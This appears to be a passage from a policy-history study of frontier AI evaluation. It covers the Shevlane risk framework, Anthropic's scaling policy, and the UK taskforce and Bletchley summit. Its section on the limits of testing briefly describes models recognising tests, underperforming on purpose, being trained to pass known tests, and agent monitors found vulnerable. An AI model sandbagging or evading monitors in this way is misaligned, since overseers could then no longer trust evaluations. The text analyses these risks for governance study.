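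Shevlane and colleagues set out to catch risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to answer two questions about a model. One was whether it has capabilities that could cause such harm, and the other was whether it tends to use them harmfully, which they called alignment. They listed nine dangerous capabilities:

- attacking computer systems
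- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating them
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- planning over long periods
- building other AI systems
- recognizing whether it is in training, under test or in use
- spreading copies of itself

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also lets evaluators warn about a model's capabilities before anyone has solved the harder problem of measuring its alignment.

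They wanted testing to begin on smaller models before a major training run, continue at intervals during the run, and be repeated before and after release. Developers would do some of the testing because they know their models best, and outside researchers and independent auditors would do the rest. Bad results could lead a developer to pause training or cancel a release, so the paper advised companies not to promise customers a firm launch date. It asked policymakers to track dangerous capabilities, fund outside evaluators, require external audits of highly capable models, and write evaluations into the rules on releasing AI.

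A government could adopt the first two of these requests without passing a new law. A minister could announce a testing body, a budget and a list of companies that had agreed to cooperate, and leave compulsory audits for later.

### A survey of experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) provided evidence that specialists supported the idea. The researchers, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, asked 92 experts to rate 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. Dangerous capability evaluations and third-party model audits each won agreement from 98 percent of respondents, with average scores of 1.9 and 1.8 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

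These figures are less impressive than they look, because respondents agreed with nearly every practice, and average agreement was 85.2 percent. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised the scores, since it is easier to endorse an audit than a particular auditor with particular powers. They also acknowledged that their list probably favoured people they knew. They didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

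Company staff made up about half the sample and were the most favourable group overall, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. Their support seemed weaker for practices that would give others more control. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development when a test finds dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 among everyone else, and 0.5 on notifying a government before releasing a powerful model. Those differences were not statistically significant in so small a sample, but they fit a pattern in which companies accept testing more readily than the constraints that may follow from it.

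### Anthropic attaches consequences

Anthropic (2023) tried to specify those consequences in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September. It credited Christiano and ARC Evals with developing the framework and thanked ARC Evals for substantial help with the commitments. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeeded on 50 percent of a set of autonomous replication tasks.

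Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model approached a level for which it had not yet prepared the required protections. It would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The tests would trigger early, leaving a buffer of about sixfold in effective compute.

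The two numbers work together. Suppose a model would become dangerous at an amount of effective compute D, so that the warning test triggers at D/6. In the worst case, a model just misses the trigger at one test and Anthropic tests it again only after a fourfold increase. It then stands at:

4 × D/6 = 2D/3

The test is meant to identify the model while it is still a third short of the danger point. This works only if Anthropic has set the trigger correctly, which requires estimating that point for a kind of model that no one has built. Anthropic admitted that it was "building the airplane while flying it". It had not defined level 4 and promised only to do so before training a level 3 model.

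### How the proposal met Kingdon's criteria

By the autumn the proposal was in good shape on all four of Kingdon's survival criteria, though it passed some more easily than others.

Third-party evaluation was technically feasible, but only in part. ARC Evals had shown that a small team could run the tests, and officials could copy the procedure. Specialists were less sure that the tests would distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, which was what the tests' backers wanted them to do.

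Third-party evaluation fit well with the values of the specialists who worked on AI risk. The narrow sample in Schuett's survey matters less here than it would in a poll of all AI experts, because Kingdon's criterion concerns the specialists in a policy field. Evaluation also suited people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was, since sceptics could expect models to pass and pessimists could expect an early warning. Researchers who cared more about present harms had less reason to be satisfied, because a test for autonomous replication does not show what data a company took or how it treated its workers.

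The cost was tolerable, especially for governments. Barnes admitted that careful evaluations were expensive but argued that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a risky model should spend at least a few percent of that on checking it. Three percent of a $200 million training run is $6 million. Testing could also delay a company's launch.

The public and elected politicians were likely to accept evaluation because they already knew the idea from other industries. Shevlane and colleagues compared it with safety checks on food, drugs, cars and airliners. Politicians could back it without opposing AI, choosing between growth and safety, or immediately taking any product off the market.

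The companies had to accept it too, because in 2023 no government had a law that gave outside evaluators access to unreleased models. Barnes thought any reasonable developer would sign a commitment that applied only to truly dangerous models, and that companies held back because they doubted the measurements and did not trust the auditors. She also expected them to agree more readily to conditions they thought would not apply to them soon. A company that considers its next models harmless gives up little by promising to stop if a test shows otherwise. This also suggests a less generous reading of the early cooperation, since OpenAI risked little by allowing the GPT-4 test. The model was unlikely to fail, and OpenAI had published no commitment about what it would do in that case.

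Barnes had planned how voluntary practice would become law. Advocates would write good standards before governments became heavily involved, get friendly companies to sign up, and then tell officials, "okay, now what we want you to do is make this mandatory". Officials would be glad to use work that someone had already done. Schuett and colleagues described the same path in general terms, from company experiments to best practices, then to standards and law. The plan resembles Kingdon's account of advocates who prepare a solution and wait for a window. It also risks regulatory capture, because companies help write the rules they will later have to follow.

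The dates support the claim that the entrepreneurs had the proposal ready. OpenAI published its account of ARC's work in March, before the UK announced its taskforce in April. The two papers came too late to influence that announcement but were available before the White House commitments in July and the Bletchley summit in November. Anthropic published its policy between those two events and, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, linked it to the British government's call for such policies.

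### What a test can't show

A test can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because the evaluator may have used poor instructions or the wrong tools. Shevlane and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers found that it solved problems much better when prompted to reason step by step. Anthropic wrote that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models", although its whole policy depended on keeping models below a limit.

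A model that fails every trial may still be able to succeed occasionally. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a later model, succeeded in none of 100 trials on replication tasks. If the trials were independent and equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 3 percent would still fail all 100 about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Over 1,000 attempts, the same model would succeed about 30 times. The calculation also assumes that nobody finds better scaffolding. Automatic grading can overstate success, too. A few of the GPT-4o runs passed the automatic check, but people who read them found that the model had not done the task.

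To allow for capabilities that tests might miss, Barnes and Anthropic proposed safety margins. They would fine-tune models, correct the models' mistakes by hand to see what they could do without them, set thresholds below the point of danger, and test again as tools improved. These measures make a missed capability less likely, but no one could say by how much. ARC had been unable to fine-tune GPT-4, so its best-known test lacked one of the most important measures.

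Thresholds were another weak point. Asked in June 2023 what result would make her tell a company not to release a model, Barnes said her team was still drafting the standards. Anthropic's 50 percent rule, three months later, was more exact but covered only autonomous replication. The company was still developing its tests for biological weapons and reported that experts disagreed about how the harm would occur. Evaluators had to use some judgement, and Barnes worried that an auditor's like or dislike of a company could affect the verdict. Her remedy was to write down the procedure in as much detail as possible.

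Evaluators also had to consider that a capable model might recognize a test and behave well, or do badly on purpose. Barnes replied that the models of 2023 were too weak to keep up such a deception, and that fine-tuning should reveal hidden abilities in all but extremely advanced models. The first argument holds only while models remain weak.

Testing can also do harm. Companies might train models to pass known tests, much as Volkswagen built cars to pass emissions tests, and officials might put too much trust in a passing result. Publishing test methods can also lead others to use them. ARC Evals acknowledged in *Managing risks of our own work* that the creator of Auto-GPT, a program for turning language models into agents, had said he was inspired by OpenAI's description of ARC's tests. The team thought something similar would probably have appeared soon anyway, but it removed transcripts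 and technical detail from its report.

By 2026 outside evaluators were examining models' behaviour and safeguards as well as their capabilities. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. Barnes had predicted this change in 2023. Once evaluators can no longer rely on a model being incapable of harm, they have to judge its behaviour and the safeguards around it, which she expected to be harder.

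The consequences of a bad evaluation result have become less certain. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Longterm Wiki's copy of Anthropic's policy page calls version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, a "comprehensive rewrite". That month, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate.

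## Ian Hogarth and the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation that treated existential risk as high impact but low probability. The government proposed five principles for regulators to apply and promised ways of monitoring AI risk. Seven months later it opened an institute to test the most capable AI models and explore risks including humanity losing control of AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, built the team that became this institute, although the government had begun to change course before it appointed him.

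The team had a different job when the government announced it as the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April, 26 days after the white paper, with an initial £100 million. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement from that September, the money was to help the UK "adopt the next generation of safe AI". Ministers also wanted to strengthen the country's own AI capability and find uses for the technology in public services. Safety was in the plan from the beginning, but mostly as a quality that the AI Britain used should have. The budget was easy to redirect because its purpose was so loosely defined.

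### From an essay to a government post

Hogarth, then 41, had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and co-founded Plural, a venture capital fund. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies and had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field, since 2018. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he said that the people building these companies had shown him where the technology was heading before the public could see it, and that this made him "quite uncomfortable".

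In mid-April Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* about the corporate race toward what he called "God-like" AI. In the worst case, he wrote, it could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The essay spread widely online. Less than two weeks later, the government announced its £100 million taskforce. The essay is unlikely to have caused the announcement, because departments seldom find that much money so quickly. It may well have helped him get the job of running the taskforce, though he was already well known among British technology investors.

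The government named Hogarth chair on 18 June, 55 days after it had announced the money and 11 days after it had announced the AI safety summit. He took no pay. He fits Kingdon's definition of a policy entrepreneur because he put in resources of his own, including his time, his reputation and some of his investments. His task was unusual for a policy entrepreneur because he arrived after the government had made its commitment and had to turn it into something specific. Cairney warns that broad promises often come to nothing at this stage.

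### What the post gave him

Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, so he did not have to win each meeting with a minister, as an outside advocate does, or send advice up through several layers, as a mid-ranking civil servant does. Officials in other departments knew that if they were slow to help, he could raise the matter with Sunak.

In the UK government's press release announcing Hogarth's appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised the taskforce the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which the venture capitalist Kate Bingham had led in 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines. The comparison was useful inside government because officials remembered the Vaccine Taskforce as a success, and it offered a precedent for putting an investor in charge of an urgent technical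 project and letting the project move faster than usual.

The Taskforce's £100 million was useful mainly because Hogarth did not have to spend his first months bidding for it. He told TIME that it was the largest sum any state had invested in AI safety, though leading companies were spending about $100 million on a single training run. He did not plan to compete with them at building models. Safety research needs much less computing power, so he thought a government could do useful work on the Taskforce's budget.

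Hogarth had less freedom than talk of a start-up inside government suggested. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained that it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and subject to the same Treasury spending controls as the rest of the department. The department's most senior civil servant, as accounting officer, answered for how public money was spent, and ministers were accountable to Parliament. A separate team of civil servants worked alongside the researchers. So Hogarth could set a direction and choose people, but he needed officials to arrange the contracts and payments.

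### Hiring the first team

When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, who had three years of it. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. In his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth (2023) claimed that by 30 October the research team had tripled in capacity and reached 150 years of combined experience.

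Hogarth chose this measure himself, and it is generous. It adds up the team members' years of experience, so ten people with five years each count as much as five people with ten, and it does not measure whether the team had produced a working test. Still, the hiring was fast, especially for a government department competing with companies that pay leading researchers millions of dollars a year. Hogarth told TIME that pay had not been much of a barrier, because many researchers had been hoping for a chance to do such work in government. The summit also helped by giving recruits a fixed date by which their work might matter.

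The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that some of its first recruits had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft and that others came from three AI safety research groups: the Center for Human Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, became research director while keeping his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research.

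Hogarth also assembled a seven-person advisory board. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were the AI researchers. Three members came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who had led the country's medical colleges, represented people who might use AI at work. Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, was vice-chair and linked the taskforce to the preparations for it.

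The security officials could connect the taskforce's work to threats the government already handled, which its researchers could not. Whitehall had people, budgets and secure procedures for dealing with cyberattacks and biological weapons. An AI model that could help with either was a familiar kind of problem to officials, unlike the "God-like" AI of Hogarth's essay. Hogarth told TIME that the taskforce would put near-term risks first, and he named these two.

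The first partners were mostly small American organizations:

- ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude, would help assess risks just beyond the current frontier before the summit.
- Redwood Research and a group at the think tank RAND would support the same work.
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, would study how frontier AI affects the security of computer systems. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's coding model Codex, was in charge of this.
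- The Collective Intelligence Project would lend its two founders on secondment, a temporary posting to government, to design tests of social effects.
- The Center for AI Safety would connect the taskforce with the wider scientific community.

The taskforce announced the last of these partnerships 100 days after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. By the end of October, the taskforce had 11 partners.

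The list shows how third-party evaluation entered the British government. Christiano, Bengio and ARC Evals had all helped to develop the method or propose it as policy. Hogarth recruited them during the summer, and in September he wrote that evaluations had to come from "a neutral third party". The phrase alone would be weak evidence that he took the idea from them, but the recruitment is much stronger evidence. It also explains why the work could start so soon, because his new colleagues had already run such tests and knew where the tests went wrong.

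### The officials behind Hogarth

Nitarshan Rajkumar was the lone researcher Hogarth found in June. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, had recruited him, and he had paused his PhD to join DSIT in April. He advised her on AI policy. Hogarth said Rajkumar had "materially influenced" much of what the UK was doing to invest in frontier AI safety. When Rajkumar left in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported that he had served for two years, including time at the department's predecessor, so he had probably advised government in some form well before April 2023.

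Rajkumar is the strongest candidate for early influence inside the department, because he was there around the time the taskforce was announced and Hogarth was not. But the evidence for what he did is mostly praise from colleagues. Rajkumar wrote that he had spent his two years "creating" the institute, the summit and the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers. Clifford said that few people deserved more credit for the government's new expertise. Both men knew the work firsthand, but people often speak generously of a departing colleague, and neither man identified a decision that went differently because of Rajkumar.

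Henry de Zoete worked closer to the Prime Minister. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he advised the education secretary Michael Gove from 2010 to 2013 and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the EU. He also founded companies that helped households save money, and joined the board of the Cabinet Office in 2020. He became Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where he later held a fellowship, credits him in its profile *Henry de Zoete* with leading the UK's approach to AI, including the summit and the creation of the institute. Such profiles tend to be generous about a person's role, but his post did give him direct access to the Prime Minister. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer expect access to the decision-maker to matter most while a policy window is open.

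Ollie Ilott became the taskforce's director, in charge of its civil servants. He had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, which manages what reaches the Prime Minister and passes his decisions to departments. Before that he had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team during the first year of the pandemic and worked on the Brexit negotiations. Hogarth, who joked that he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", needed someone who could get a contract signed or a security clearance moved along. Ilott's transfer is also good evidence of how much Sunak cared about the project, because he gave up a senior member of his own office for it.

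### Who changed the taskforce's purpose

The government described the taskforce differently at each step.

| Date in 2023 | Days since previous step | Step | Main purpose the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 26 (from the white paper) | Foundation Model Taskforce announced | Help the UK adopt safe AI |
| 18 June | 55 | Hogarth appointed | Safety research before the summit, alongside UK capability in foundation models |
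| 7 September | 81 | Renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce | Evaluate risk from the most capable models |
| 2 November | 56 | Became the AI Safety Institute | Test models before and after release |

The taskforce's decisive shift towards safety came between 24 April and 18 June. When the government appointed Hogarth, it had already made safety research "a key focus" for the coming months, and three leading AI companies had promised to give the taskforce early access to their models. Hogarth attributed the new direction to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. Hogarth may have discussed it with Downing Street before he took the job, but Sunak was the one with authority over the taskforce at the time. In those eight weeks, Sunak also met the heads of the three companies, shared the extinction statement and announced the summit.

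It is much harder to say who persuaded Sunak. Rajkumar was in the department, Hogarth's essay was circulating, and company heads and scientists were publicly warning about extinction. Any of them could have been enough, so this looks like the case in which several advocates each fail the counterfactual test because the others were also there. The summit also gave Sunak a reason of his own, since a country hosting talks on AI safety looks more serious if it has a team working on the subject.

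Hogarth's influence is easier to see in the second change. "Foundation Model" had described a type of technology, which a taskforce might promote, buy or regulate. "Frontier AI" referred to the most capable models, and on 7 September he described the taskforce's mission as building a research team that could evaluate their risks. Twelve days after the renaming, the government still told Parliament that the taskforce would strengthen UK AI capability and deliver uses for the public sector. By 2 November, the description of its work no longer included these aims. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gives the institute a mission to prevent "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and makes testing new models before launch its first task.

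That announcement also promised that AI developers would not be "marking their own homework". Hogarth had used the phrase in September, but it is common in Britain, so the overlap is weak evidence of his influence. The institute's staff and methods are better evidence, because it kept the team he had hired and the advisory board he had assembled, and he remained chair.

Without Hogarth, the government would probably still have had a safety team to present at the summit, because it had the money, the promised access and the date before he started. A chair with fewer contacts among AI researchers would probably have hired more slowly, and might have relied on consultants or on the companies' own tests. A small team with no results by November would also have been a poor candidate for a permanent institute.

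### The charge of conflicting interests

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies and was about to lead a public body that would examine AI companies' products. His decisions could affect the value of his shares, and he might hear about unreleased models before other investors did.

The government addressed Hogarth's conflicts of interest in a note to the press release announcing his appointment. He had agreed to several measures, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The measures would apply from the start of his role, and officials would repeat their checks as the taskforce's work changed. Selling the holdings dealt with the most direct conflict. But the note named no companies and did not mention the holdings of Plural, the fund in which he was a partner, so outsiders could not tell what interests he still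 had.

The best-known attack came that October in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens. It focused mostly on the advisory board and the researchers rather than Hogarth. Two founders of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company. Google had given money to Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the taskforce had partnered with ARC, which he had founded, while he sat on the taskforce's advisory board. The Citizens also objected to the number of people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and to the role of the movement's donors in funding frontier AI research.

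The article quoted the government's statement about Hogarth's responsibilities, then asked about the rest of the group. Neither Byline Times nor TIME identified a decision he had made in favour of a company he had invested in. The more serious worry is a subtler regulatory capture, in which everyone involved shares the industry's assumptions about which dangers matter. The Citizens suspected that talk of future catastrophe suited large companies because it drew attention away from what they were already doing. This is less convincing because the taskforce chose to start with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and current models could plausibly make both threats worse. But workers' rights and the use of people's data did get little attention.

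The government had a reasonable defence for hiring people with conflicts of interest. In 2023, almost everyone who understood frontier models had worked for, invested in or taken money from the organizations building or studying them, and a department that ruled them all out would have had to trust the companies' own accounts. That is a reason to hire such people, but not to keep quiet about their conflicts. The taskforce had said all appointments would follow DSIT's usual policy on conflicts of interest. When The Citizens asked what that meant in practice, and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, the department did not reply.

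### The institute under three prime ministers

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and was planning to open an office in San Francisco. It had also released Inspect, a free software library for testing models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Sunak lost the general election that July. Labour kept the institute and Hogarth as its chair, although bodies so closely tied to one prime minister are often closed when he leaves office.

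Labour renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that Hogarth told journalists "the institute's focus from the start has been on security". The three security officials on his first advisory board support his claim. But the government had listed bias and misinformation among the institute's subjects at its launch, and one of the taskforce's first partnerships was for tests of social effects, so the institute's remit did narrow when its name changed.

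By 2026 the institute was one of the largest government bodies of its kind. Satariano and Mozur's *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic version of their report for *The New York Times*, puts its staff at about 100 and its public funding at £360 million, and describes it as a model for other governments. Its US counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) calls the institute the anchor of Britain's influence on AI governance.

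The institute's legal position is much weaker than its reputation. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains that it sees unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It depends on American companies and the US government to keep honouring them. When ministers announced new AI protections in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The taskforce could start quickly in 2023 because it needed no legislation, but three years later its successor still had no legislation to rely on.

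Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, abolished DSIT, the institute's original department, on his first day and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Hogarth, still the chair, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganizations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The move did bring the institute closer to the prime minister, as Hogarth had been when he started.

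Several of the people who built the taskforce stayed close to government. Jade Leung, who had joined it in October 2023 and become the institute's chief technology officer, also took de Zoete's old role as the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She gave up both jobs at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). De Zoete had left in July 2024 for the Oxford fellowship. He returned in March 2026, this time under Labour, as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. By November he was one of the institute's two directors, continuing the work Ilott had begun.

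That month *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) described growing risks from AI. It said that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. De Zoete and Burnikell also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

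The institute had itself become a policy entrepreneur, with better access than Hogarth had when he wrote his essay. Burnham was under pressure from both its letter and a recent cyberattack, which the government believed had used AI tools and which had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the journalist Tom Ough credits the attack and the letter together with getting Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

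## Matt Clifford, Jonathan Black and the Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak announced an AI safety summit on 7 June 2023, before his government had settled the date, the guest list or what it wanted guests to agree to. Less than five months later, 28 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a joint declaration at Bletchley Park. Two temporary appointees, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, led the preparations. Like Ian Hogarth at the taskforce, they took over a commitment Sunak had already made, but they could still affect who came, how the meeting worked and what the countries signed.

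### The Downing Street meeting

Sunak and Chloe Smith, then the Technology Secretary, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the joint statement issued that day, reports that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and voluntary safety measures that the companies were considering. Sunak argued that AI safety would increasingly need international work and that the UK was well placed to lead it. The three executives agreed to work closely with the new taskforce.

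TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a livelier account, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. After polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. He wanted to know why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit planned for November and got each of them to promise his government early access to new models.

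The dates in this account conflict. The declaration can only be the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak confirmed this order when he responded to the statement that day. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he told broadcasters he had met the company heads "last week".

He may have seen a signed draft early, since the center had been circulating the text for weeks. TIME's sources, recalling the spring of 2023 for an article published 20 months later, may also have merged the meeting with a later conversation. No direct evidence supports either explanation. The joint statement shows that existential risk came up on 24 May, but TIME's account is too unreliable to show that the extinction statement was the reason.

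### What Sunak wanted from a summit

Sunak announced the summit on a visit to Washington, the day before he met President Biden. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the experts' warning of the previous week but was mostly about Britain. It ranked the country third in the world in AI, behind the US and China, said the sector had 50,000 jobs and argued that leaving the EU let the UK act faster. Hassabis and Amodei provided approving quotes, and the American data company Palantir used the occasion to announce a new European headquarters for AI in the UK.

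ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak also wanted a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The summit produced neither. Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit* (2023) reported that he wanted to make the UK the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation. Reporters also saw the summit as part of a struggle to show that Britain still mattered after Brexit, as Ada Derana's *UK to host world’s first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) put it.

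In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, doubted that winning votes at home was much of a motive for the summit. He thought voters would hardly notice it, and that the effort behind it suggested Sunak was thinking about his legacy. He also mentioned speculation that Sunak might want a job in Silicon Valley if he lost the next election, but offered no evidence for it.

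None of this shows that Sunak's worry about AI was insincere, since he could have called a summit because he feared the technology or because he wanted to look like a world leader. His public language changed over the summer and autumn. At London Tech Week in June, an interviewer asked him whether he believed there was an existential risk. He talked about jobs and misuse by "bad actors", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement two weeks earlier, was speaking alongside him.

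By 26 October Sunak was arguing, in almost the same words as the Center for AI Safety's statement, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, as with pandemics and nuclear war. The Independent reported that he also warned against acting too quickly in the same speech.

### The two representatives

The government named Clifford and Black as the Prime Minister's representatives on 10 August, 64 days after announcing the summit and 83 days before it began. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a note the law firm published for clients that day, listed what was still undecided: the date, the guests, who in government was in charge, what the meeting should produce, the role of civil society and whether China could come. Many people doubted that the summit would take place on time.

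Black was a career civil servant on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. He had been the UK's "sherpa" (a leader's chief negotiator) for the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, and a deputy national security adviser. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people find co-founders and start technology firms, and chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. Ministers pointed out in the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* that very few people from the private sector had ever held this kind of diplomatic post.

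Both the AI companies and the government already had reason to listen to Clifford. TIME describes him as on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies and credits him with helping to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023. Clifford writes on his own website that he "led the design work". If he did, he was, like Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the people who influenced the government before Hogarth arrived. But that claim is his own, and neither source specifies what he contributed to the design.

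Clifford worked on the summit for about ten weeks, then spent two weeks handing over. His testimony to MPs and a long podcast interview provide most of the detailed first-hand evidence about the preparations, so his role is much better documented than Black's. Black, a career diplomat, probably did a good deal of the negotiating with other governments. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford also praised the department's AI officials for their work abroad. He described contact with the White House and the US Department of Commerce that was weekly at first and daily toward the end.

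In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, Clifford described how his experience as an investor fell short. Shares give everyone in a company a reason to work toward the same goal, and he had to learn how people influence each other without them. He had also started with a narrow idea of what Britain could trade with technology companies over AI. The same companies were unhappy about the Online Safety Bill at the time, so his negotiations were part of a much wider relationship.

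Clifford told ChinaTalk that he had been "playing on easy mode". He thought government could get things done when there was clarity, urgency and political protection from the top, and said that more talented people than him had gone into government without these and come out disillusioned. His account is useful evidence about policy entrepreneurs because he had an incentive to credit his own skill instead. Clifford had two of Kingdon's three resources before August, a claim to a hearing and connections, but Sunak's backing made them effective inside government. We can't learn much about the third, persistence, from only ten weeks.

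### Why the organizers hurried

Clifford made the case for speed to MPs, calling the autumn of 2023 the calm before the storm. GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to have 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion each. Larger investment generally brought greater capability, but nobody could predict in advance what a particular model would be able to do, and companies would then release it to a very wide public.

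He began his explanation of safety with who might get hold of powerful capabilities and how to limit their access. He also raised the danger of handing social and economic processes to AI systems, but assured the committee that this was "not a doom and gloom story". Like Hogarth, he led with the kind of threat that government departments already handled, such as a terrorist seeking a biological weapon, whereas the extinction statement had not specified how AI might lead to catastrophe.

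International bodies including the G7, the OECD and the UN were already discussing AI. Clifford complained that UN processes usually take a long time. He told ChinaTalk that Sunak believed the UK was small and nimble enough to act within a limited window. Sunak also had his own deadline, because he had to call a general election by January 2025.

### The invitation to China

Inviting China was the most contested decision in the preparations, and parts of Sunak's Conservative Party opposed it. Clifford argued that an international discussion of how to govern AI would not be credible unless the organizers at least invited China, by most measures the second-strongest country in the field. Sunak made the same argument in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), conceding that the invitation "might not have been the easy thing to do".

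Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that leaving China out would not have slowed its AI development at all. He assumed that Sunak had obtained American consent before inviting China.

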